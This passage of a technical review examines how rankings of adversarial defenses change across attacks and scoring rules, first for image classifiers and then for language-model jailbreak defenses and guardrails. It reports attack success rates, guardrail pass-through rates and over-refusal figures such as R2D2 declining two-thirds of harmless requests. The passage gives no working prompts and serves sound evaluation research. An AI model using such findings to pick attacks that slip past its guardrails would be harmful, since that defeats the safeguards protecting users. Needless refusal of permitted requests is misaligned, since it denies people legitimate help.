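The L2-trained ResNet-50's lead over the L-infinity-trained one depends entirely on the JPEG attack. Each model does better on four of the eight attacks. Summed over all eight, the L2 model leads by 31.4 points, but its lead on JPEG alone is 32.8. Without JPEG, it trails by an average of 0.2 points per attack, which is effectively a tie.

An evaluator who runs only four of the eight attacks can choose them in 70 ways. The L2 model ranks first in all 35 selections that include JPEG, but in only 14 of the 35 that don't.

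Much depends on the L-infinity model's 6.9% accuracy under JPEG, which seems low. Three other models with L-infinity training (a ViT-base, a ConvNeXt-base and a small Swin transformer) score between 39% and 53% on the same attack, but they have newer architectures and trained with half the budget (4/255 instead of 8/255). A typing error is unlikely, because the model's eight printed accuracies average 9.96%, which matches its published UA2 of 10.0%. Results for a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 4/255 also support the low figure. Its UA2 is 7.9%, so its eight accuracies add up to about 63 percentage points. If 39 of those came from JPEG, it would average only 3.5% on the other seven attacks, where the 8/255 model averages 10.4%. L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s are therefore probably weak against JPEG, although the measurement itself could still be faulty.

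An earlier experiment also favored L2 training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 against 32 attacks of five types, comparing five L2 training budgets with five L-infinity ones. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against the other four types (L2, L1, JPEG and Elastic). The advantage in that experiment therefore extended beyond JPEG, including to warps, where the 2023 models are level (11.9% and 11.8%). The two studies share several researchers and an architecture, so they aren't fully independent. L2 training is probably the better baseline, as Kaufmann and colleagues recommend, but the 2023 suite provides little evidence for that beyond one attack.

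### What the eight attacks are a sample of

Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as a model's expected accuracy over a distribution of adversaries, but they compute it using eight equally weighted attacks. Nobody knows the real distribution. Dai and colleagues point out that infinitely many attacks leave an image's class unchanged, so any benchmark can include only some of them.

Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight core attacks from their 19 for diversity and for effectiveness on models of different sizes. There are 75,582 ways to choose eight attacks from 19. The eleven left out include Whirlpool, which twists parts of the image, and Klotski, which cuts it into blocks and shifts them. Three others run a standard gradient search. Edge changes the pixels along outlines, HSV works on a different colour encoding, and Prison changes the pixels inside grey bars laid over the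 image. These three would probably favour models trained against norm attacks, as JPEG does.

It is still useful to ask how uncertain DINOv2's lead would be if the eight attacks were a random sample. The calculation is the same as for test images, with attacks in their place. Take the difference between two models on each attack, let s be the standard deviation of those differences, and divide by the square root of the number of attacks:

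SE = s / √k

For DINOv2 and the ViT-base, s is 22.5 points, so the lead of 1.9 points has a standard error of 7.9. Rerunning the attacks from new random starting points changes UA2 by only about 0.1 points. DINOv2 wins in 40 of the 70 possible four-attack suites, and the ViT-base wins in the other 30.

Models with similar training are easier to rank. The ViT-base and the ConvNeXt-base both had L-infinity training, and the ViT-base leads by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Dropping any one attack leaves it ahead. Adding attacks is meant to inform comparisons between different kinds of defense, but those comparisons have the widest margins of error.

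The strengths, or budgets, chosen for each attack also matter. Kang and colleagues deliberately picked mismatched budget ranges from their own results, which made the L1 and Elastic attacks look stronger than they did over the full ranges. They therefore drew only conclusions that would hold if the budgets were spaced differently.

### Attacks that count more than once

A plain mean gives more weight to attack families with more members. The nine attack types in MultiRobustBench include three pixel-norm attacks, two JPEG attacks, two warps (StAdv and Elastic), one colour attack and one based on perceptual distance. If Kaufmann and colleagues had included a second JPEG attack, and each model had scored the same on both, the ViT-base would lead DINOv2 by 28.8% to 26.2%.

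Attacks that look different can produce almost the same ranking. Elastic bends the image and Kaleidoscope covers it with polygons, but their rankings of the eight models have a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Gabor's ranking has a correlation of 0.83 with Elastic's and 0.71 with Kaleidoscope's. The correlation is about 0.8 between JPEG and Snow, but about −0.4 between JPEG and Elastic. Averaging Elastic, Kaleidoscope and Gabor into one score, and JPEG and Snow into another, leaves five scores. The ViT-base has the highest mean across these five, at 26.1%, against 25.7% for the runner-up.

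Other groupings are also defensible, and correlations over eight models are rough. The correlations also depend on which models are included. Four of these had no adversarial training, so attacks that separate those four from the rest will seem alike. But giving all eight attacks equal weight is no less arbitrary than using this grouping.

### Five ways to combine the same scores

Evaluators also have to choose how to turn a model's accuracies into one score. The table applies five rules to the eight models.

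| Model | Mean accuracy | Scaled mean | Mean place | Lowest accuracy | Does a rival dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 27.7 | 78.1 | 2.5 | 14.2 | no |
| ViT-base, L-infinity | 25.8 | 69.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 | no |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity | 22.3 | 60.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 | no |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 19.2 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 | no |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 17.7 | 50.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | no |
| Swin-base | 15.2 | 45.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | no |
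| ResNet-50, L2 | 13.9 | 38.9 | 6.1 | 0.3 | yes, the ViT-base |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity | 10.0 | 29.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | no |

The **scaled mean** divides each accuracy by a reference accuracy for that attack, so that hard attacks count as much as easy ones. The competitiveness ratio takes its reference from models trained directly against the attack. Here the reference is the best accuracy among the eight models, so each score depends on which other models are in the table. The order is the same as for the plain mean, but DINOv2's lead grows because Pixel, where the best accuracy is only 17.2%, now has as much weight as JPEG.

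Ranking the models by their mean place across attacks limits how much one attack can contribute. Under this rule, ConvNeXt-V2-large overtakes the ConvNeXt-base. DINOv2 stays first even without Kaleidoscope, because its huge margin on that attack counts for no more than a narrow win. The drawback is that adding other models can change the order of two models whose accuracies stay the same. ConvNeXt-V2-huge and Swin-base are tied in the table, but including the two weakest of the ten models puts Swin-base ahead.

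Ranking models by their **lowest accuracy** under any attack moves both adversarially trained ResNets ahead of the three large models whose accuracy the JPEG attack reduces to zero. DINOv2 is first again, but its lowest scores, on Snow and JPEG, come from the plain PGD search that overstated its L-infinity robustness. If a better JPEG attack reduced its accuracy to zero too, it would drop from first place to a tie for last, so this ranking rule needs the most reliable attacks.

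One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every attack and better on at least one. A dominated model can't win under any weighting of the attacks, so the result doesn't depend on duplicate attacks or on how the scores are scaled. But dominance settles few comparisons. Of the ten models, it eliminates only the L2-trained ResNet-50 and the two ResNet-50s without adversarial training. Adding attacks makes it even less decisive, because a new attack can stop one model from dominating another but can't make one dominate unless the two were tied on every previous attack.

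Neither the ViT-base nor DINOv2 beats the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 on every attack, because the ResNet-50 narrowly leads the ViT-base on Glitch, by 0.6 points, and DINOv2 on Snow, by 1.4. It still couldn't come first on any weighted mean, because the average of those two rivals' scores is higher than its own on every attack.

### When the average and the worst case disagree

The MultiRobustBench website lets visitors rank models by average competitiveness ratio or by lowest ratio on any attack. The two rankings have no model in common in their top three.

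| Defense | Lowest ratio | Place, worst case | Place, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual training with variation regularization | 3.30 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Perceptual training | 3.04 | 2 | 6 |
| Manifold regularization | 2.47 | 3 | 4 or 5 |

A score of 3.30 means that on at least one attack, the best of the 16 defenses reaches only 3.3% of the accuracy that direct training achieves. If direct training reached 50% accuracy, the defense would classify fewer than 2% of images correctly, while guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Dai and colleagues conclude that every defense they tested does worse than guessing in the worst case. The defense that leads on average, with a ratio of 67.76, must have a lowest ratio below 2.47.

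Differences of less than a point between such scores are hardly a reason to choose one defense over another. Even a small change to the formula can change the order. When Dai and colleagues divided each defense's lowest accuracy by the reference models' lowest accuracy, which may come from a different attack, the same three defenses ranked highest but in reverse order.

A worst-case score can also depend almost entirely on one attack type. When Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with perceptual training for 200 epochs, its average ratio generally rose but its lowest ratio fell, and they traced the fall to Elastic. When they added a million synthetic images, the average improved but the overall worst case barely moved, again because Elastic dominated it. Within individual attack types, the lowest ratio improved on six and fell considerably on StAdv and ReColor, but the overall worst case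 reflected neither change.

### A procedure for choosing a defense

The steps below use the per-attack scores first and leave any single average until late.

1. Publish the accuracy on every attack and at every strength, together with clean accuracy and accuracy on the seen attack.
2. Remove every defense that a rival dominates. Ignore differences below a margin fixed in advance, such as two points, so that a trivial win doesn't save a weak model.
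3. Recompute the ranking with each attack dropped, then with each family of similar attacks dropped, and report the range of places for each defense. With enough attacks, resample whole families at random as well.
4. Repeat this with a second rule, such as mean place, and note which defenses lead only under one of them.
5. Rerun the attacks that decide between the remaining candidates with a stronger search, then choose according to the attacks that seem most likely in use.

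MultiRobustBench lets visitors choose which attack types count toward the scores and compare up to five defenses attack by attack. These choices don't change the official ranking.

For the ten ImageNet models, the two-point margin also removes the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, which leaves six candidates. Their places among all ten models, with one attack dropped at a time, cover these ranges:

| Model | Range of places |
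|---|---|
| ViT-base, L-infinity | 1–2 |
| DINOv2 | 1–3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity | 2–5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 3–5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 4–6 |
| Swin-base | 6–7 |

Only the ViT-base and DINOv2 ever come first. UA2 leaves out the L-infinity attack, but a deployed model may well face it. Counting it as a ninth attack puts the ViT-base ahead by 29.3% to 26.3%, even if DINOv2 is credited with the 15.3% it scored under the weak search. The ViT-base is therefore the safer choice for anyone who expects attackers to alter pixels directly. DINOv2 is the better candidate for someone mainly worried about warped images or shapes pasted over them, provided its lead on Elastic and Kaleidoscope remains under a stronger search.

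## Do defenses of language models change places in the same way?

The rankings of chat model defenses also change when new attacks are added. As with images, a defense usually ranks high on the attack its developers trained it on, and some new attacks break almost every defense. The evidence is thinner, though. Studies of these defenses rarely publish rank correlations, so most of the coefficients below were calculated from published success rates.

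Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a harmful answer anyway. Some defenses retrain the model, while others add a separate part, such as a guardrail that blocks suspicious prompts or answers. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so lower is better.

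Evaluations of language model defenses lack two features of image evaluations. A language model's answer has no correct label, so evaluators rely on a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether the answer is harmful. No norm bounds the attack either, so evaluators have no budget to set equal for two defenses or scale between two attacks.

### Defenses trained against one attack

*HarmBench* (2024), an early standardized comparison, ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. It also introduced R2D2, a defense that trains a model against GCG, a gradient-based attack. Among the 19 open models with complete results, R2D2 ranks first under GCG, with an attack success rate of 5.5%. Under TAP, in which another language model writes the prompts, it ranks 14th, with 60.8%. For Zephyr, a similar model without this training, the rates were 69.5% under GCG and 66.5% under TAP. The training therefore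 lowered the success rate by 64 percentage points under GCG but by less than six under TAP.

Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between results under GCG and TAP is 0.42, or 0.53 without R2D2. Most of these models differ in their ordinary training rather than in special defenses, so this correlation is only loosely comparable to the image results.

*MixAT* (2025) allows a closer comparison because it tested nine adversarially trained versions of one model, Zephyr. The table shows how often GCG and PAP, an attack based on persuasion, succeeded against each version. "Continuous" training perturbs the numbers that represent the text inside the model instead of changing the words. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that each version answered.

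| Defense | Attacks used in training | GCG | Place | PAP | Place | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | GCG | 0.0% | 1 | 65.0% | 9 | 33.6% |
| MixAT + GCG | PAP, GCG, continuous | 2.5% | 2 | 0.0% | tied 1 | 56.4% |
| CAT, published version | continuous | 5.0% | 3 | 40.0% | 7 | 50.8% |
| DualAT | PAP, continuous | 10.0% | 4 | 2.5% | tied 3 | 47.2% |
| CAT, retrained | continuous | 12.5% | tied 5 | 25.0% | 5 | 50.0% |
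| MixAT | PAP, continuous | 12.5% | tied 5 | 0.0% | tied 1 | 74.0% |
| LAT, first version | continuous | 20.0% | 7 | 30.0% | 6 | 38.4% |
| LAT, second version | continuous | 45.0% | 8 | 62.5% | 8 | 93.2% |
| PAP-AT | PAP | 55.0% | 9 | 2.5% | tied 3 | 94.0% |

With tied defenses sharing the average of their places, the squared differences add up to 128, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 128)/(9 × 80) ≈ −0.07

A defense's rank against GCG therefore does not predict its rank against PAP. Most of the mismatch comes from two specialized defenses. R2D2 falls from first against GCG to last against PAP, while PAP-AT rises from last to a tie for third. Without them, rho is 0.53. TAP and PAIR both use a language model to write prompts, and rho between their rankings of all nine defenses is 0.90, so the similarity of the attacks matters here as it does for images.

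The researchers used only 40 harmful requests, so each one changes the success rate by 2.5 points, and a success rate of 25% has a standard error of almost 7 points. The order in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain R2D2's 65-point difference.

### Guardrails and other added parts

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) measured the share of attacks that three guardrails let through. Llama Guard let through 3% of GCG attacks, JBShield 72% and GradSafe 77%. For AutoDAN attacks, the figures were 21%, 46% and 4%, so GradSafe moved from last to first. All three let through more than 98% of the multi-turn conversations in ActorAttack. An attack that passes a guardrail can still fail, because the model may refuse. Even without a guardrail, ActorAttack succeeded only 16.3% of the time.

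*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guardrail configurations on Llama 3 8B against nine attacks. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, blocked all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet but let through 94% of TAP's prompts. Ranked by attack success rate, it tied for first on the collected prompts (0%) and came last under TAP (17%). The rank correlation between these two attacks is 0.40 across all 13 configurations and 0.74 without Prompt Guard. A single unusual defense can lower the correlation here, as HE did in the printed rows of OODRobustBench.

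The evidence that Prompt Guard has a high pass rate is stronger than the evidence that it ranks last. TAP attacks succeeded 13% of the time against Llama 3 with no added defense and 14% or 15% of the time against four other configurations, all on the same 100 requests. The best two configurations scored 3%, and the 14-point gap between them and Prompt Guard is more than three standard errors.

*TeleAI-Safety* (2025) is the largest comparison, testing 29 defenses of one model, Vicuna-7B, against 19 attacks. The rank correlation (rho) between results under GCG and PAIR is about 0.22. By the usual conversion, an estimated 43% of pairs of defenses change order between the two attacks, compared with 35% for L-infinity image defenses under StAdv. Some of these reversals are due to sampling error, because 12 of the 29 defenses have similar attack success rates under GCG, between 2% and 10%.

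Some individual moves are much too large for that explanation. A filter that blocks improbable text held GCG to 3% but PAIR only to 53%. C-advipo, a defense that changes the model's training, ranks first of 29 under the Morpheus attack (1%) and last under the DRA attack (55%).

The order can also change with the model that a defense protects. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested five defenses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and reported the share of attacks that each defense stopped. These are the averages over their 13 attacks:

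| Defense | Mistral | Place | Llama | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| CircuitBreaker | 71% | 2 | 77% | 3 |
| LlamaGuard | 69% | 3 | 58% | 4 |
| Aligner | 45% | 4 | 39% | 5 |
| SelfReminder | 31% | 5 | 91% | 2 |

SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it helps Mistral less because Mistral has weaker safety training. Hidden State Guard, which monitors activity inside the model, ranks first or ties for first under 11 of the 13 attacks on both models. But it ranks last on both under MultiJail, a set of prompts in different languages, and its results under the other attacks give no reason to expect this.

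Rankings do hold in some tests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selected three combinations of defenses on older models and then tried them on two newer ones. The combinations ranked in the same order on both, reducing attack success by 100.0%, 92.3% and 90.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96.3%, 96.1% and 84.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, three combinations are very few, and the first two are effectively tied on Gemini.

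### Attacks that break nearly every defense

In the TeleAI-Safety tests, the average defense cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 58% to 15%, but cut that of the "Past tense" attack only from 54% to 44%. Success rates for "Past tense" ranged from 35% to 54% across the 29 defenses. With 342 requests, two defenses must differ by about 7.5 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test, so much of their order under this attack could be noise.

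Wang and colleagues tested X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that succeeded 91% of the time against Llama 3 alone. Of the 13 guardrail configurations, only GradientCuff brought the rate below 85%, to 64%. With the others, the rate was as high as 97%.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) shows both a collapse and a reversal in one table. The new attack, Inpainting, produces prompts with a diffusion model, a different kind of text generator. It succeeded 98% of the time against undefended Llama 3 8B.

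| Defense | GCG | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 92% | 94% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT-GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |
| LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| Diffusion-only | 20% | 23% | 88% |

The four earlier defenses all fail badly under Inpainting, although MixAT-GCG does somewhat better than the other three. Diffusion-only moves from last to first, and rho over the six defenses is −0.39. But Diffusion-only and DAT were both trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that Inpainting uses, so it is a seen attack for them. The reversal is similar to an L2-trained image model ranking first under an L2 attack. Diffusion-only is also a poor defense overall, because another attack, BoN, breaks it 88% of the time. DAT, which adds continuous training, is the only one of the six to hold up reasonably well under all five attacks.

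### What judge error does to a ranking

A judge's mistakes count as successes or failures of the defense. TeleAI-Safety applied 19 judges to the same answers from undefended Vicuna. For PAIR, the attack success rate ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the judge, with 18% from HarmBench's classifier and 96% from GPT-4. But for AutoDAN, the rates from all 19 judges were within two points of each other.

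*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT, a popular judge, had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip at matching the human labels. They probably do better in ordinary use, because the set leaves out every answer that StrongREJECT considered safe, including plain refusals that any judge should recognize.

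The researchers correct a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Correcting for the judge's precision can change the order of defenses only when that precision differs between them. Suppose a judge flags 40% of answers as harmful for defense A and 30% for defense B, and people agree with 30% of its flags for A but 60% for B. The corrected rates are 12% and 18%, so A becomes the better defense. This correction ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, and the rate of missed answers could also differ between defenses.

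The judge's precision may well differ between defenses, because defenses change how a model writes, and it also varies by attack. BoN makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a judge with a low false-positive rate is likely to produce a false positive eventually, and a single one counts as a successful attack. The 88% for Diffusion-only under BoN comes from StrongREJECT, and human checking might lower it considerably.

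Smaller changes to the judge affect rankings less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and found a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means that on average 5.5% of model pairs, or less than one of the 15, switched order. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) varied both the benchmark and the scoring method, and one of its 13 models, near the middle of the ranking, ranged over nine places.

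### Refusals, human attackers and changing models

Ranking language models by attack success rate alone ignores wrongful refusals, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Robust accuracy, by contrast, already counts errors on clean images. In the Zephyr comparison, R2D2 leads under GCG but refuses two-thirds of harmless requests, while the undefended model answers 98.8% of them. MixAT + GCG has the lowest success rate when an attacker may try every attack (7.5%, against 15.0% for plain MixAT), but it refuses 44% of harmless requests, while plain MixAT refuses 26%. Which of the two is better depends on how much wrongful refusals matter.

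Fixed attack suites also understate what human attackers can do. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert-guided tests found roughly ten times as many broadly effective jailbreaks as random search did on the two susceptible models. Many guardrail scores come from weaker tests. Wang and colleagues, for example, optimized GCG's prompts only against the language model. An attacker who also targeted the guardrail might do better, and the guardrails that now lead under GCG might not keep their lead.

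Commercial models can change between evaluations, sometimes without notice. HarmBench tested the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 24.5% of the time against the June version and 2.8% against the November version, but the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. The human-written jailbreaks succeeded 11.3% of the time against the June version of GPT-4, so the update to GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed the two models' order on these jailbreaks without any new attack.

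The same model can get very different scores under attacks with the same name. In HarmBench, attacks on R2D2 succeeded 60.8% of the time with TAP and 24.3% with PAP, but in the MixAT tests the rates were 15.0% and 65.0%. The two studies used different sets of requests, and only HarmBench's included requests for copyrighted text. Differences in how they ran the attacks probably matter too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about relative safety rest on success rates that aren't comparable. Rankings that combine results from several papers are therefore unreliable, and even the correlations within a single table describe only one team's versions of the attacks.

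## Do reversals show overfitting to the evaluated threat model?

A reversal alone doesn't show overfitting, because the defense that moves up may be unusually good against the new attack. In the CIFAR-10 ranking by Li and colleagues, for example, HE and AS rose because they lie far above the trend, while most of the leaders on the seen attack are only slightly below it. Experiments that change one thing about a defense and measure its scores on both the seen and new attacks are better evidence. They show that models can overfit to their training attack, at least when the training budget is large. The evidence that leaderboards have made the whole field overfit is much weaker.

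### Three meanings of "overfitting"

People use the word for three different problems, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization in training | A model fits its training attack at the expense of other attacks | The same model, trained harder against one attack and tested on others |
| Selection by leaderboard | Researchers keep whichever methods raise one published score | Older and newer methods, tested on attacks that nobody could have tuned for |
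| Robust overfitting | A model fits its attacked training images and gets worse on attacked test images | Training and test images under the same attack |

A reversal under a new attack type could come from specialization or from selection, and it doesn't show which. Robust overfitting concerns new images, not new attacks, so a reversal isn't evidence of it.

### Robust overfitting can change a ranking without a new attack

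Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity attacks of size 8/255 and tested it throughout training. Its accuracy under attack reached 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Networks trained without attacks usually keep improving on test images, or level off. Rice and colleagues found the same drop on four datasets and under both L-infinity and L2 attacks. On ImageNet under L-infinity, accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%.

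This affects rankings because teams stop training at different points. The published result for TRADES, 56.6%, came from a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from early in training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, TRADES reached 55.9% at its best and fell to 49.4% by the end. An early-stopped TRADES model beats a fully trained model with plain adversarial training by 8 points, but only ties with an early-stopped one. An evaluator who finds a reversal should therefore check how each team chose its checkpoint.

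### Larger training budgets

The best evidence for specialization comes from Kang and colleagues, who trained ImageNet-100 models with increasingly large L-infinity budgets. At budgets of 16 and 32, the L-infinity score was higher than at any smaller budget, but mUAR was lower than at 4 or 8.

The score fell even more under L2 attacks, which mUAR doesn't include, from 73.6 at budget 4 to 60.0 at budget 16 and 41.9 at budget 32. Robustness usually carries over well from one norm to another, so an unusual choice of test is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 30 points.

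Another possible explanation is that these models became worse classifiers, since their clean accuracy dropped by 13 points between budgets 4 and 32. The L2-trained models in the same study can be used to test this.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9% | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8% | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 600 | 84.7% | 40.0 |
| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 50.5 |

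L-infinity and L2 training reduced clean accuracy by similar amounts, but mUAR fell by 10.5 points with L-infinity training and rose by 10.5 with L2 training. The L2 model with 68.3% clean accuracy has an mUAR almost 19 points higher than the L-infinity model with 70.8%. Lost clean accuracy therefore can't explain the fall in mUAR by itself. It may still contribute, since mUAR stopped rising between L2 budgets of 2,400 and 4,800 while clean accuracy fell by another 8.5 points.

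Kang and colleagues also trained a model on both L-infinity attacks with budget 16 and L2 attacks with budget 4,800. Its L-infinity score was lower than that of the model trained on L-infinity attacks alone (81.5 against 89.1), but its mUAR was much higher (50.9 against 37.5). It scored almost the same as the model trained only on L2 attacks. Each training step used whichever attack gave the higher loss, so most steps probably used the L2 attack.

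How much this matters for leaderboards is less clear. RobustBench's ImageNet table uses a budget of 4/255, which is budget 4 in this experiment, and up to that point the seen score and mUAR rose together. mUAR clearly falls only above budget 8. Even the model with budget 32 has more than twice the mUAR of an undefended one (31.8 against 14.0), so specialization removed only part of the benefit of adversarial training.

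### Larger models

Larger networks tend to do better on the seen attack, but much of that gain doesn't carry over to unseen attacks. Li and colleagues compared three sizes in each of three model families. The table gives the scores of the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over the six unseen attacks, and their adversarial effective robustness (the distance from the trend).

| Family | Seen attack | Unseen attacks | Effective robustness |
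|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 60.9% to 64.8% | 33.6% to 33.9% | +0.4 to −1.2 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 32.0% to 43.6% | 13.7% to 17.2% | −0.5 to −3.5 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 52.7% to 57.8% | 26.9% to 28.0% | +1.1 to −0.6 |

Effective robustness falls in every family, which Li and colleagues describe as a dramatic impairment, but accuracy on unseen attacks still rises from the smallest to the largest model. Among the nine pairs of models within a family, only the two largest WideResNets reverse order, and they are 0.2 points apart on the unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, a gain of 3.9 points on the seen attack came with a gain of 0.3 points on the unseen ones, where the trend predicts 1.8. Someone who counts "no gain elsewhere" as overfitting could fairly cite this result, but it doesn't show a larger model becoming less robust.

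In the MultiRobustBench study, Dai and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10 in four ways: against perceptual attacks, L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks, and a mix of three norms. The two smaller networks generally did better, with higher competitiveness ratios. They suggest that larger models are more likely to overfit to the attack types used in training.

Specialization doesn't explain the results for single attacks very well, at least for perceptual training. Larger models did worse, by the lowest ratio within each attack type, under the perceptual attacks they had trained on, and better under StAdv and ReColor, which they hadn't. Specialization should produce the opposite pattern. A more likely cause is that the larger networks had too little data for their size, which would also explain their lower clean accuracy in that experiment. Specialization remains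 plausible for L-infinity training, where the 101-layer network had much higher clean accuracy than the small ones but still a lower ratio.

### Longer training

Longer perceptual training looks like a case of robust overfitting, because during the second half of training the models lost robustness to the attack they were training on and gained it against most others. The lowest ratio under perceptual attacks started to fall after about 100 epochs, while under the unseen attacks other than Elastic it was generally highest at the end of training. Longer training also raised the average ratio but lowered the worst case, which by itself would look like another case of specialization.

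This training did not include Elastic attacks, which caused the fall in the worst case. When Dai and colleagues added them to the training, the curves hardly changed. This is some evidence against specialization, but it is not decisive, because the added attacks had a strength of 0.7 while the test used strengths up to about 1. The hardest test attacks were therefore still outside the training budget.

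For models trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks, the lowest ratio fell during the first 50 epochs and then stayed about level. Dai and colleagues explain that an untrained network guesses, so it gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 images right under any attack. Training makes the network more accurate, but attacks can then reduce that accuracy. The early fall is therefore relative to an untrained model that has no practical use.

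Their stability constant is a more direct measure of specialization. It is the steepest change in accuracy between an attack that the model trained on and another attack of similar difficulty:

stability constant = max |accuracy under P₁ − accuracy under P₂| / |difficulty of P₁ − difficulty of P₂|

P₁ is an attack used in training, P₂ is any attack in the test, and an attack's difficulty is the error rate of a small network trained directly against it. The calculation includes only pairs of attacks whose difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. In every kind of training Dai and colleagues tried, the constant rose as training went on, so the accuracy gap between seen and unseen attacks widened. Part of this widening is unavoidable, because the gap also grows when accuracy under the seen attack improves and accuracy under the others stays the same.

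### Gains that shrink without reversing

Li and colleagues report that the most robust models lose the most accuracy when the test changes. This pattern alone doesn't show overfitting, because it appears whenever the trend line for unseen against seen accuracy has a slope below one. Their strongest CIFAR-10 model, BDM, drops by 35 points from the seen attack to the unseen ones, while FBF, a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training, drops by 18.5. The fitted line predicts drops of 33 and 18 points. BDM still leads FBF by 11 points on unseen attacks, compared with 27 on the seen one.

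Gains on the L-infinity score also carry over to larger budgets, L2 attacks and colour changes, which would be odd if they came only from fitting one attack. Some changes to training improve robustness to unseen attacks more than the trend predicts. Li and colleagues compared five advanced kinds of data augmentation with ordinary random cropping, on a vision transformer and a WideResNet. All ten combinations raised accuracy on unseen attacks, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points, and all ten raised effective robustness. Nine also raised accuracy on the seen attack, so adopting one of these methods only for its leaderboard score would also have improved robustness to unseen attacks.

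More data also seems to reduce specialization. In CIFAR-10 tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, L2 training lost its advantage over L-infinity training once both had 50 million generated images, although the models also had smaller perturbation budgets. Dai and colleagues found that a million synthetic images lowered the stability constant for both L-infinity and L2 training. This suggests that the attack used in training isn't the only thing that determines how far a model specializes. With L2 training, however, the extra images raised the average ratio but made the worst case worse.

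A defense may also never have been designed to resist the new attack. If an L-infinity model has 5% accuracy under StAdv and would have had 0% without adversarial training, the training did not make it worse against StAdv. Showing overfitting would require a comparable model that was trained less hard against L-infinity attacks and withstood StAdv better. The training-budget experiment includes such comparisons, but leaderboards usually don't.

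### What happened when researchers reused ordinary test sets

Image classification without attackers had a similar problem, since researchers had been choosing methods by their scores on the same test images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. They split the difference in error into three parts:

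error on old test set − error on new test set = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalization gap

The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning models on the old test set, which corresponds to selection by leaderboard. The distribution gap comes from differences between the two sets of images, such as one being slightly harder. The generalization gap is the chance error in the new sample, at most about one point for ImageNet.

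Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. One model's drop doesn't show how much is due to tuning and how much to harder images, so Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning were the cause, they should have dropped further, and progress on the new images should have levelled off. Instead, each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet with about 1.1. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), by the same team, had already reported smaller drops for more recent models.

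The order of the models hardly changed. None of the 15 models that Recht and colleagues list in the main text moved by more than three places. The best ImageNet model fell from first to third, but only because the top three on the new images all scored 72.2%.

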